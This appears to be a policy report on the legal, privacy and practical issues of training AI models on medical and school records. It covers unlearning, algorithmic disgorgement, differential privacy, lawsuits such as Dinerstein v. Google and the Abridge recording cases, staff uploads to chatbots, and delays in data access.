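Retraining without the person's records is the only sure way to remove their influence. Retraining may be affordable for a fine-tuned model, because the developer can return to the starting model and repeat only the last stage. If Alder's notes are as long as those from the family practices, they contain about 3.6 billion tokens. NYU Langone's estimate of $180,000 covered 707 billion tokens and a model with about one billion weights. At the same price per unit of computing, three passes over Alder's notes with a model nine times larger would cost about $25,000. The company could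 collect withdrawals and retrain twice a year. Retesting the model and replacing it in every hospital would probably cost more than the retraining.

Unlearning is meant to avoid that expense. A common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted records, making the model less likely to produce their text, while training normally on other records to preserve its abilities. In 2024, MUSE, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues, tested eight methods on models trained on news articles and books. Most methods reduced copying, but only one avoided serious leakage of which texts had been in the training data. The methods also worked poorly for repeated removal requests.

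Text that a model has unlearned can come back. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that when unlearning methods also tried to preserve general ability, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. That rose to 83% after the team compressed the weights to four bits each, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. Newer methods may do better, but a hospital should ask for tests on the compressed version too.

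Ordinary further training does not reliably remove records from a model. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of the passages a medical model had memorised survived fine-tuning on a new task. Filters that block known outputs leave the model's weights unchanged, and persistent users may get around the filters. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's claim that training is permanent is too strong if the company can retrain the model, but close to true once others have downloaded it.

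### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete models along with the data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to a 2019 settlement over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo app, 90 days to delete all models it had developed "in whole or in part" with improperly obtained user data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that an algorithm is a product of its data, so a company that keeps the algorithm keeps the benefit of the violation. The closest precedent for Birch's pupils is a 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which applied the remedy to children's data.

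The words "in part" make the remedy severe, because a developer that mixed a small improper dataset with billions of tokens from other sources could lose the whole model. That is a strong deterrent, but it can also deprive hospitals of a useful tool because of a few records.

The FTC may now be moving away from requiring deletion. Law360 reports that a 2026 settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas over allegedly deceptive data practices did not require them to delete data. FTC commissioner Mark Meador said all options remained available but a remedy had to solve the problem. Alder and Birch would therefore do better to require destruction of the model in their contracts than to rely on the FTC to order it.

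European regulators can also order a developer to erase a model. The EDPB says regulators must consider whether erasure is proportionate and may accept retraining instead. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later use, although regulators can still penalise the training.

### Limiting memorisation in advance

Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, puts a ceiling on membership inference. If S in its formula stands for every model that would lead an attacker to conclude that Maria's notes were in the training data, the formula becomes:

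P(attacker accuses | notes included) ≤ e^ε × P(attacker accuses | notes left out) + δ

In Askari and Golnari's test, the attack on the larger radiology classifier caught 12.4% of training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other records. At that false alarm rate, with δ close to zero, no attack could catch more than 0.27% of training records if ε were 1, or 5.5% if ε were 4. If ε were 8, the formula would set no useful limit, though a real attack might still catch far fewer records than the formula allows.

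The loss of accuracy depends on the data and the strength of the privacy guarantee. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained models on 193,311 chest X-rays and reported that the average diagnostic score fell from 90% to 87% at ε = 7.89. Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) found steep losses under strong guarantees, both on X-rays and in predicting deaths in hospital, and patients from minority groups had less influence on the resulting models. Ziller and colleagues (2024) found that even very weak guarantees could stop attackers from reconstructing scans, with little loss of accuracy.

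A developer can also try less demanding steps first. Askari and Golnari recommend simpler classifiers or shorter training, which reduced leakage with little or no loss of accuracy. Neither step comes with a mathematical guarantee, so Alder would still need to test the finished model on its most exposed patients.

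## Lawsuits, investigations and penalties

An institution that shares records unlawfully may face action from a regulator, a state attorney general or the people the records describe, depending on which law it broke.

| Law | Who enforces it | What they can do | Can the patient or student sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | HHS, the Justice Department, state attorneys general | Civil penalties, prosecution, supervised corrections | No |
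| FERPA | US Department of Education | Withhold federal funds, bar a recipient from a school's records for at least five years | No |
| State laws on medical privacy and wiretapping | State authorities | Fines, court orders, prosecution | Often, in some states for a fixed sum |
| COPPA | FTC, state attorneys general | Civil penalties, orders to delete data | No |
| GDPR | National regulators | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, orders to stop | Yes, if the person suffered damage |

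HIPAA's civil penalties can exceed $2 million a year for repeated violations of one provision. Someone who knowingly discloses PHI to sell or profit from it can go to prison for up to ten years.

HHS can act even if nobody misuses the records. In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 to settle HHS's claim that the clinic had handed over the X-rays of 17,300 patients without a business associate agreement. The recipient had offered to digitise the images in return for the silver in the films. A hospital that gives a vendor identifiable notes in return for cheaper software makes a similar exchange.

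State attorneys general have been able to enforce HIPAA since 2009, and they also enforce their own states' laws. In November 2025, the attorneys general of California, Connecticut and New York reached a $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate Education, which sells software for tracking students' progress. A hacker had used a former employee's login to access data on millions of students.

The Department of Education usually closes a FERPA case once the school promises to correct the problem. The five-year ban may therefore be a greater risk to an AI company. It applies if the company passes on identifiable records improperly or fails to destroy them after a study.

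Patients and students cannot sue under HIPAA or FERPA, so they rely on other laws. They can argue that the institution broke a promise in its admission form, breached medical confidence or recorded them illegally. In some states, patients can also use HIPAA as evidence of the care a hospital should have taken. Students in California will be able to sue suppliers under AB 1159. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people can be compensated for even minor damage caused by a GDPR breach, but not for the breach alone.

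### Dinerstein v. Google

The best-known American lawsuit over sharing medical records for AI training failed because the patient who sued could not show that the sharing had harmed him. In December 2016 the University of Chicago and its medical center agreed to send Google the records of every adult patient treated from January 2010 to June 2016. Google used them to train models that predict events such as hospital readmission.

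According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020), the records covered diagnoses, procedures, drugs, test results and vital signs. The researchers called them "de-identified" in a 2018 article, which also noted that Chicago had left in the dates of service and free-text notes. The other hospital in the study, at the University of California, San Francisco, had not.

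Records with exact dates don't qualify as de-identified under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, but a limited data set may include such dates, and the agreement called the file a limited data set. The University of Chicago may therefore have been allowed to share the dates but wrong to let anyone call the records de-identified. The agreement also prohibited Google from trying to identify patients, according to Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023).

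Matt Dinerstein stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, carrying a phone with Google apps that he said recorded his location. He argued that Google could match this location data with the dates in the records. This was plausible, since few patients would have the same start and end dates for two separate stays. But he did not allege that Google had identified anyone.

Dinerstein's main claim was that the university had broken its promises. On admission, patients agreed that the hospital could use their information for approved research with minimal risk, and that they would receive no share of any commercial value. The hospital promised to make all efforts to protect their privacy, and said in its privacy notice that it would get written permission before selling medical information. Google had granted the university a perpetual licence to use the trained models for its own non-commercial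 research, which Dinerstein considered a payment for the records.

Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer dismissed the case in September 2020. She found it "a close call" whether a patient could sue in federal court over a broken promise that had cost him no money, but decided that he could. The consumer-fraud claim failed because it required actual damages, and Dinerstein's argument that he might have paid less or chosen another hospital was not enough. She also rejected the idea that patients have a property interest in their health data (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2020). The contract claims failed because he had not alleged an economic loss, whether or not the licence counted as payment. She also doubted that Illinois courts would recognise a new right to sue for breach of medical confidentiality.

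In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It ruled that Dinerstein had no standing, meaning he had not suffered the kind of injury that allows someone to sue in federal court. According to the case-law website Midpage (2023), the court reasoned that a broken promise was not enough without a concrete harm, and that the hospital's gain did not mean the patient had lost anything. It considered the risk that Google would identify him speculative because Google had agreed not to and had not tried.

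The appeals court did not decide whether the university had complied with HIPAA or kept its promises, and its rule on standing does not bind state courts. The ruling was therefore narrower than the "major win for privacy compliance officers" described in Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023). Judge Pallmeyer had also cited a 2018 decision by the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, that losing the benefit of a bargain is an injury in itself. Similar claims might therefore get further elsewhere. The ruling does show that a ban on re-identification can be useful to a hospital, even though patients had no part in agreeing to it.

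### Patients who say hospitals recorded them

Unlike Dinerstein, patients who sue over recorded consultations can claim that someone recorded a private conversation without asking them. At least four such suits involve Abridge, the transcription tool at the centre of the Dayton case.

| Hospital group | When | Main legal claim | Alleged link to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp HealthCare, San Diego | Filed in state court, November 2025 | California's laws on recording and medical confidentiality | Unclear |
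| Sutter Health and MemorialCare, California | Filed in federal court, April 2026 | The same, plus the federal wiretapping law | "Model improvement" as a possible use |
| Allegheny Health Network, Pittsburgh | Reported in November 2026 | Pennsylvania's wiretapping law | The reported claim concerns recording |
| Dayton Children's Hospital, Ohio | Reported in November 2026, in federal court | Recording and sharing without informed consent | Abridge used recordings to improve its products |

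**Sharp.** Jose Saucedo learned from the notes of his July 2025 appointment that it had been recorded, according to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). The notes included a statement that he had been told about the recording and had consented. He says neither happened and the software inserted the statement automatically. According to his complaint, the clinic apologised and told him the file might stay on Abridge's servers for about a month. Sharp has declined to comment on the litigation.

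Saucedo estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California law allows $5,000 for each illegal recording, so a class of 100,000 could in theory claim $500 million, while his own claim for one visit might be worth $5,000. Much of the pressure on Sharp therefore depends on whether a court certifies a class, which would let Saucedo sue on behalf of other patients in the same position.

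In *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, Sisson reports that Abridge said in 2020 it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of de-identified conversations from consenting patients. He could not establish whether it also trains on recordings from its hospital clients, and the company did not respond. Abridge advises doctors to follow their organisation's rules on consent and offers them a short script for asking patients.

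**Sutter and MemorialCare.** *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which the law firm Potter Handy filed for three patients, lists improving models among the reasons people outside the hospitals may have had access to the recordings. The patients state this as a belief, without direct evidence. They rely partly on California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which allows a patient $1,000 for a negligent release of records without proof of loss. Dinerstein's consumer-fraud claim failed for lack of such proof. A federal court will still require a concrete injury.

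*Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported the Allegheny suit on 5 November. Pennsylvania, like California, generally requires everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording. Its wiretapping law allows at least $1,000 in damages.

A mother has sued Dayton Children's Hospital over its use of Abridge, an AI recording tool, in the care of her two children, which included mental health services. She alleges that nobody told the family about the tool before or during the visit, according to WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026). She wants the court to stop the hospital from using Abridge and to award damages. She also alleges that the hospital had adopted Abridge in all its clinics by May 2025, though a local report from about that time put its use at roughly a quarter of providers. The hospital disputes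 the allegations and describes its tools as secure and HIPAA-compliant.

By early December 2026, no judge was reported to have certified a class in any of the four cases. Van Alstin writes that the Dayton case has been "awarded class-action status", but this probably means only that the mother filed it as a proposed class action. Judges rarely certify a class within days of a filing, because the defendant, here the hospital, has a right to oppose certification.

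#### How much the alleged training matters

In California and Pennsylvania, patients may win if they prove that a doctor recorded them without consent, regardless of what Abridge did with the audio. Ohio and federal law generally let one participant record a conversation without the others' consent, so the doctor's consent may be enough unless the recording had a criminal or wrongful purpose. The Dayton case is therefore more likely to depend on what happened to the recordings afterwards. Since 1999, Ohio's Supreme Court has let patients sue over unauthorised disclosure of their medical information.

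A hospital can reply that Abridge works for it, so sending the audio is like giving a tape to a typist. That defense is good if Abridge only writes notes, but much weaker if Abridge also trains products for other customers. HIPAA's permission to share records with contractors becomes doubtful in that case for the same reason.

Federal judges in California disagree about when a software supplier counts as an outsider listening in under the state's wiretapping law. Some ask whether the supplier actually used the conversations for itself, while others ask only whether it could. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a judge took the second view and let customers sue over recorded service calls, because Google was allegedly able to use them to train its models. Google's terms said it would not do so without its business clients' permission. On that view, a contract that bans training may not protect a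 hospital unless the software also makes training impossible.

A Washington State judge ruled that patients have no right to obtain ambient AI recordings, because the audio serves administrative purposes and resembles a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The ruling concerned access, not consent, and its reasoning fits a recording that the hospital soon deletes better than one that a supplier keeps to train a model.

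Class certification will be difficult if consent varied from visit to visit, because a hospital can argue that the court would have to hear what each doctor said to each patient. Patients can reply that a standard policy, or an automatic statement in every chart, raises the same question for everyone. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that a California judge certified four classes of Facebook users over tracking tools on health providers' websites. But those tools run the same way for every visitor, while a doctor may forget to ask some patients for consent.

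### Staff who put records into AI tools

In several incidents that came to light in 2026, staff or researchers at health institutions put patient records into AI tools without authorisation. The risk that such records will be used for training depends on the tool, because some consumer chatbots train on what users type unless they opt out, while products for hospitals usually do not.

At Weill Cornell, radiology patients' information was entered from 10 to 20 June, The HIPAA Journal reported. The institution discovered the entries on 6 September, 78 days after the last one, and published its notice on 5 November, 60 days after the discovery. HIPAA allows at most 60 days to tell patients about a breach. The material also included health-care providers' names and accession numbers, which hospitals use to label scans. It did not include patients' names, which reduced the danger to them, but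 the institution still had to notify them because anyone with access to the hospital's systems could look up a record number.

The Johns Hopkins incident was more serious for each patient because the file contained names. A worker at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool that the institution had not approved (Colon, 2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*). The spreadsheet also listed dates of admission and treatment, record numbers and drugs given between May and September (*Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients*, 2026). The hospital alerted 3,182 patients and offered credit monitoring (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*).

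An internal review found the upload. The hospital had the worker delete the prompt, the conversation and the file, and asked the AI company to delete its copy. Credit monitoring is a poor remedy here because the file held no Social Security numbers or financial account details. Patients might reasonably want to know whether the company kept the file and whether any model was trained on it.

In California, Loma Linda University Health (2026) announced a similar mistake in a study that an ethics board had approved. On 25 May, someone accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform. The file may have contained record numbers, dates of birth and details of orthopaedic care. The board's approval did not cover the upload.

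Even incidents that affect few patients can expose very sensitive material. An employee of a mental health facility run by Washington State repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing patients' names, diagnoses and medications. The state notified the families of 12 patients there, and a similar incident affected four patients at another state hospital. The HIPAA Journal also cites a survey in which 40% of hospital staff said they had seen colleagues use unapproved AI tools and 20% admitted using them. Hospitals probably announce only a small share of such incidents.

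### Fines over data that were not anonymous

European regulators have fined companies that built health databases on the assumption that coded records were anonymous. In September 2024 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Cegedim Santé €800,000. The company sells software to doctors' practices, and some of the doctors had agreed to share patient data for research and statistics. The records did not include names, but they contained each patient's year of birth, sex, allergies, diagnoses, prescriptions and test results.

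Cegedim Santé gave each of a doctor's patients a single code, so anyone with the data could link a patient's visits to that doctor. The CNIL found that the resulting histories were detailed enough to identify someone, which made them personal data. The company therefore needed either the CNIL's authorisation or a declaration that it met the official standard for health databases, and it had neither.

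Italy's regulator fined the company Thin €15,000 in 2023 on similar grounds. Thin collected patient data through an add-on to family doctors' software, and the add-on replaced each patient's identity with a code computed from it. The regulator ruled that the codes did not make the records anonymous, because the company could still tell patients apart and follow their histories.

Both fines predate the Court of Justice's *SRB* ruling on coded data. A company in Cegedim Santé's position could now argue that it had no realistic way to identify anyone. That argument would probably fail if the histories themselves revealed who the patients were, as the CNIL found. The fines were small for a large business, but a model trained on such a database would also be at risk of an erasure order.

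### Edmodo and the consent of schools

The closest American precedent for Birch is the FTC's 2023 case against Edmodo, a website where teachers assigned work and exchanged messages with their classes. The FTC alleged that Edmodo collected information from children under 13 without valid consent and used it for advertising. Edmodo had told schools and teachers in its terms that they were responsible for obtaining parents' consent.

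The FTC objected that Edmodo could not pass its own legal duty on to schools, particularly when it had not properly explained what it collected. Schools also could not authorise advertising, because it is not an educational use. Edmodo, which had already closed its American service, agreed to a $6 million penalty but did not have to pay it because it lacked the money. It also agreed to an order that covered any models it had built with the improperly collected data.

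The same limit would apply to Birch's essay supplier if it trained a product for other customers. The case also shows that a large penalty may be impossible to collect. Birch therefore needs to prevent misuse while the supplier still wants Birch's business.

### Errors that recur

**It is a mistake to call a file anonymous without examining it.** Anyone who looked at the Chicago data would have seen the dates in the first few rows. A hospital can have someone outside the project check a sample against the legal standard the hospital says the file meets, then try to find a patient they know about. If Alder labels a file "de-identified" and it still contains a date such as 3 March 2025, the file does not meet the Safe Harbor standard, and the reviewer should ask for the expert's certificate or the data use agreement.

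**Treating a record of consent as consent.** If Saucedo is right, Sharp's charts falsely showed that patients had consented, and only patients could have corrected them. A hospital could phone 50 randomly chosen patients in the first week of recording and ask whether their doctor had mentioned it. Even if all 50 said yes, the true failure rate could still be about 6%, or 6,000 of 100,000 patients. The check would catch a widespread failure but not every lapse. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it asks for written consent every year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit.

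Edmodo's advertising and the training alleged at Dayton both raise the problem of using data for a purpose nobody mentioned. Before a tool goes live, an institution can ask the supplier to list every use of the data, then compare the list with its own notice to patients or parents. Sisson found that the privacy policy on Sharp's website was dated 14 April 2003. The date alone was a reason to review the policy, because the hospital could not have described an AI transcription tool that early.

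**Leaving staff to choose their own tools** Weill Cornell had a policy against what happened, and Loma Linda's study had ethics board approval, but neither the policy nor the approval could detect an upload. Software that flags record numbers leaving the network might have alerted Weill Cornell on 10 June, ten days before the entries stopped, although it would miss a photograph taken on a personal phone. An ethics board can also ask researchers to name every AI tool they plan to use and say where each one sends the data. Banning tools without offering an approved alternative is unlikely to work when one worker in five admits to using unapproved ones.

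## What the rules cost in time, money and missing data

An institution that refuses a data request avoids the risk of a lawsuit, but useful research may wait for years or never start. Nearly all measurements of these effects come from academic studies of health records. A company that wants identifiable notes for a product has weaker legal grounds than a university, so it can expect to wait at least as long.

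### Waiting times

Published "access times" often cover only the wait for approval, according to *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records*, and leave out the applicant's further wait for the data.

In Finland, a permit authority called Findata decides requests for records that are combined from several organisations or come from private providers. It has three months from receiving a complete application, according to Suomi.fi, a Finnish public-service website. Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025) gives a median of 82 days for 2024. Findata made 340 decisions that year, of which 114 granted new permits, 183 concerned amendments and 22 concerned data requests, a separate category. Refusals appear to be rare, since they could account for at most the remaining 21 decisions. The figures don't include anyone who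 gave up before applying.

In England, routine requests were once fairly quick. NHS Digital, which then ran the national health datasets, received over 1,000 applications a year and took a median of about 50 days up to May 2018, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS Digital data review May 2019 update* (2019). Most complaints concerned unusual requests, some of which researchers could not submit because of problems with the legal basis. *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (Sudlow, 2024), a review commissioned by senior health and statistics officials, found that access through NHS England often took many months or years. NHS England now gives no standard timeline because the wait depends on the request and on demand, according to its *Data Access Request Service (DARS)* page.

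Delays are longest for studies that link records from several organisations. *The road to hell winds on* (Taylor, Pagel and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that used linked English data to study congenital heart disease. The first required 39 documents and involved 11 regulators, and the last dataset arrived two and a half years after the start. The second mostly reused data that the university already held, but permission to reuse them took 22 months, and the additional datasets took another 18. Data holders charged £55,650 for the first project and £24,456 for the second.

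This is one team's experience, and the pandemic caused part of the delay. Researchers whose projects went smoothly also have less reason to write about them. But a pilot for the European Health Data Space had similar problems. *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* (Forster, Garcia Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in Denmark, Finland, France and Norway that expected to wait about six months for a permit and six more for the data. Some teams received their data only after 18 months, which left them less than six months for the analysis.

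Researchers typically wait six to twelve months for maternity records from Ireland, even when the records are anonymised, according to *Accessing Anonymised Data from Ireland's Maternal and Newborn Clinical Management System*.

There is no comparable national figure for data use agreements at US medical centres. According to UIDP's *Time to Agreement for U-I Sponsored Research*, universities have no standard way to measure how long their research contracts with companies take, and fewer of them track data use agreements at all. The University at Albany's *How long will the Data Use Agreement review process take?* estimates that review takes four to six weeks, or longer if the parties negotiate terms. A cancer study of World Trade Center rescue workers needed agreements with 13 state cancer registries, and completing all its legal agreements took two years and seven and a half months, according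 to *Combining Three Cohorts of World Trade Center Rescue/Recovery Workers*.

Hospitals can be slow even when a company only wants to install a finished model. At five UK hospitals that agreed to test software for detecting spinal fractures, the data-protection paperwork took 5 to 13 months after the contract was signed, according to *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm*. NYU Langone estimated 30 days of computing to train Lang1, so paperwork could easily take longer than training.

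### What the law forbids and what institutions decide

Some refusals follow directly from a statute. In another project of the same European pilot, Croatia's tax authority declined to share data on individuals because of tax confidentiality, according to *Feasibility of mapping cross-country population coronavirus disease 2019 metrics*. In England, researchers may use the national collection of GP records only for Covid-19 work, the limit at issue in the Foresight dispute.

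Many delays have causes other than the rules. *Waiting for data* (Mello, Triantis and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews with US university officials who negotiate data use agreements, concludes that inefficient procedures, incomplete information and unresponsive researchers may matter more than disagreements between lawyers. Research Professional News' *Inefficiencies in crafting data use agreements are a bigger problem than 'overlawyering'* reports that the 59 officials named slow replies from researchers and administrators' own workload as the two biggest barriers. Officials have an obvious reason to blame researchers, but they also blamed their own offices.

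Data suppliers can add their own demands. In Times Higher Education's *Academics frustrated by delays in releasing research data* (2020), Mello said that some companies with very low-risk data insisted on security so expensive that researchers had to cancel projects. Many companies also wanted the right to withhold findings, which universities generally refuse. These demands protect companies' commercial interests more than anyone's privacy.

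Lack of staff can block a request even when the people concerned have agreed. *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment* describes a request for New Zealand government records on 859 people who had consented. Seven of eight agencies approved it, and the eighth declined because it lacked the capacity. Taylor's team waited six months for NHS England to assign a case officer to a later study. Three of the nine data extracts for the team's first two projects arrived with missing fields or detail, and correcting one of them took 17 months.

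| Obstacle | Example | Would changing the law remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A statute bars release | Croatian tax records | Yes |
| The holder collected the records for one purpose | GP records in England | Yes |
| Holders interpret the same law differently | Data minimisation in Norway and France | Partly, though clearer guidance might be enough |
| The holder lacks staff | New Zealand ministry | No |
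| The parties reply slowly | US universities | No |
| The institution requires a contract that the law does not | De-identified US data | No |

The third row is the hardest to classify. To limit the data in Forster's project, Norway asked for less detailed variables and France cut the sample to 12 million people. Sudlow found that British data holders also apply the same law differently, and that some GPs fear breaking it by accident. These GPs are being cautious, partly because the law is unclear.

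The last row often reflects sensible caution, because a contract can forbid resale. *Can I have your data?* explains that institutions may have policies requiring a contract even for records de-identified under HIPAA.

Legal review can also be quick. England's Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises on setting aside the duty of confidence, met its 60-day target for a final outcome on 99% of the applications it reviewed in 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to the creation of the new Health Data Research Service*. Most of a two-year wait must therefore come from other approvals and preparing the data.

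The costs of these rules have been measured less in education than in medicine, but one American case shows that public opposition can stop a lawful project. inBloom, a non-profit organisation with $100 million from two foundations, built a shared store of pupils' records for school districts and their software suppliers. In early 2014 a New York court dismissed a lawsuit by parents who wanted to keep the state's data out of it. The legislature then banned the arrangement. Other states had already withdrawn, and inBloom closed that April. Districts that remember inBloom may refuse to share records even when FERPA allows it.

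### Finland before and after its 2019 law

Finland offers the closest thing to a measurement of how much access rules alone hinder research. Its Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data created Findata and required researchers to work in approved secure environments. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* (Brück, Sanmark and colleagues, 2024) compared the number of permits for research on existing records before and after the act.

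The team fitted a trend line to the permits that each of four university hospitals approved before the act and extended it to 2023. The lines predicted about 587 new permits in total. The hospitals approved 234, and Findata approved about 78, a figure adjusted for a fifth hospital that lacked earlier data. The shortfall was 275 permits, or 46.9%.

The estimate probably overstates the loss because Brück and colleagues count each Findata permit only once, though each covered an average of 2.2 to 2.6 hospitals. In their chart of yearly totals, they count each permit once per hospital to make the years comparable. Using that method in the estimate would reduce the loss to between 26% and 31%, which would still be substantial. The team acknowledges that researchers may also have applied for fewer, larger permits.

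The GDPR had no clear effect on the number of permits after 2018, and permits for other kinds of medical research did not fall when the Finnish act took effect. This suggests that the act's own procedures caused the drop. In a 2021 survey of 430 Finnish doctors, 79% said that getting a permit had become more complicated, and 42% said they had not started a study because of such problems. Frustrated doctors were probably more likely to answer the survey.

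Parliament has since changed the law. Since May 2026, applicants who need data from several public bodies can apply either to Findata or to the individual bodies, and Findata can allow work in a foreign environment after a risk assessment, according to Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*. The reform makes fees more transparent but does not aim to lower them.

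### Who goes missing

Asking every patient for consent can leave the sickest patients out of a dataset. In 2004 Jack Tu and colleagues described a Canadian stroke registry whose nurses had to obtain consent from patients or their families. Only 39% of eligible patients enrolled in the first phase and 51% in the second. In hospital, 6.9% of enrolled patients died, compared with 21.7% of those not enrolled. Some of the patients who were not enrolled had died or left the hospital before a nurse could ask them.

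If half of all stroke patients enrol and those death rates hold, 14.3% of all stroke patients die, but only 6.9% of those enrolled do. A model trained on the enrolled patients could underestimate the risk of death by about half, and testing it on other enrolled patients would not reveal the error.

In 2009 Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that had asked patients for permission to use their medical records. About two-thirds of the 161,604 patients agreed. Those who agreed differed from those who did not in age, sex, income, health and other respects, but the size and direction of the differences varied between studies, so a developer cannot apply one standard correction for the bias.

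An opt-out system usually loses fewer people than opt-in consent. If only one stroke patient in twenty were missing, with the same death rates for included and missing patients, the true death rate would be 7.6% and the dataset would show 6.9%. The average opt-out rate can hide a higher rate in a particular town or ethnic group, which a hospital can check for by comparing rates across groups.

A model can be less accurate when groups are missing from its training data. In 2020 Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues trained chest X-ray models on datasets with different proportions of men and women. Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. The team chose those proportions deliberately, so the experiment shows the effect of an imbalance regardless of its cause.

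Institutions' decisions about sharing can also leave people out of training data. Amit Kaushal and colleagues found in 2020 that, among US studies whose training data they could trace to a location, 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York. Thirty-four states contributed no patients. Privacy rules are not the only reason, because large research hospitals are concentrated in a few places.

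### Large datasets built within the rules

Epic's Cosmos covers more than 100 million patients, and other large collections exist in countries with stricter rules. UK Biobank, which follows more than 500,000 volunteers through their health records, has over 30,000 users, according to Sudlow. *European Health Data & Evidence Network* reports that 25 organisations in 11 countries put records on more than 67 million patients into a common format.

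Standard procedures make a large difference. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports that 90% of the research cohorts in a British dementia network accept its standard legal agreement, and that their committees take a median of 28 days to decide. A study of 52 databases, in which the organisers sent code to each data holder and collected the results, took about 18 months from draft protocol to publication, according to *Best Practices to Design, Plan, and Execute Large-Scale Federated Analyses*. Most of these networks serve research that needs statistics rather than a trained model, and a trained model could still face a privacy check before release.

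Education has smaller collections. The PERSUADE corpus, which researchers and developers have used to build marking software, contains more than 25,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, about a sixth of what Birch holds.

### What patients, parents and students accept

People generally support research on health records, but their support depends on who wants the data and why. Sudlow reports that 15 to 20 years of UK surveys and focus groups have consistently found strong support, with more caution about organisations that might profit. In a 2016 survey for the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, just over half of British adults supported commercial research on health data and about a quarter opposed it.

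In a 2018 survey of 4,000 American adults by Rock Health, a digital-health investment firm, only 11% said they would share health data with a technology company, compared with 72% who would share it with their doctors. The question did not mention de-identification or a medical benefit, so the answers probably reflect general distrust more than views on AI training. In an American experiment reported in 2013, David Grande and colleagues varied both the purpose and the user of health data. The purpose mattered more to participants than the user did, and they preferred research to marketing.

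Distrust can also reduce the data available to everyone. After the NHS announced a new collection of GP records in 2021, more than a million people in England opted out of research and planning uses within a few months, and the government postponed the collection. If it had explained the plan better beforehand, many of those people might not have opted out.

Parents appear more cautious than patients. In a 2025 poll by PDK, an American educators' association, nearly seven in ten respondents opposed giving AI software access to pupils' grades and personal information. Dirk Ifenthaler and Clara Schumacher surveyed 330 university students in 2016 and found that they wanted software that adapted to their learning but would not share all the data it needed. None of these surveys covered Birch's proposal to release essays without names, so we can't predict from them how Birch's families would respond.

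### Testing the two main positions

**The rules deprive useful AI of data.** Advocates of wider sharing argue that good models need large and varied datasets, and that legal barriers keep datasets small. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues call limited access to diverse data one of the most significant barriers to AI in health care. The Finnish figures and the long waits for linked records support this argument, and the Canadian registry shows that requiring consent can make data less accurate as well as scarcer.

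But very large datasets exist, so the rules do not stop training in general. They are hardest on small teams, unusual research questions and projects that link records from several holders, while a company such as Epic can spread the legal work over hundreds of hospitals. Much of the delay comes from staffing and procedure, which a weaker privacy law would not change. Standard contracts and more staff would probably help Taylor's team more than a new exception in the GDPR.

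**De-identification rules let too much through.** Critics argue that HIPAA allows hospitals to sell records that someone could still trace to patients. Measured re-identification rates are low on average but higher when conditions favour re-identification, and nobody knows how often anyone tries. The surveys support a separate objection, whatever those rates are. Many people care who receives their data and for what purpose, but HIPAA treats a cancer researcher and a data broker alike once records meet its de-identification standard.

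This objection is strongest against unrestricted sales and weaker against a pool with access controls, a ban on re-identification and a stated medical purpose. Such a pool is closer to what people say they accept. Tightening the definition of de-identified data for every use would also burden the researchers who already wait longest.

Current American rules can therefore favour the company's request, even though it is the less popular one. Alder's university team needs an ethics board's approval to study identifiable notes, while the company needs only an expert's certificate and a contract to buy de-identified notes for its product. Alder can reduce this imbalance without waiting for Congress by offering universities a standard agreement with a deadline for its own reply, and by publishing the purposes for which it will never sell notes.
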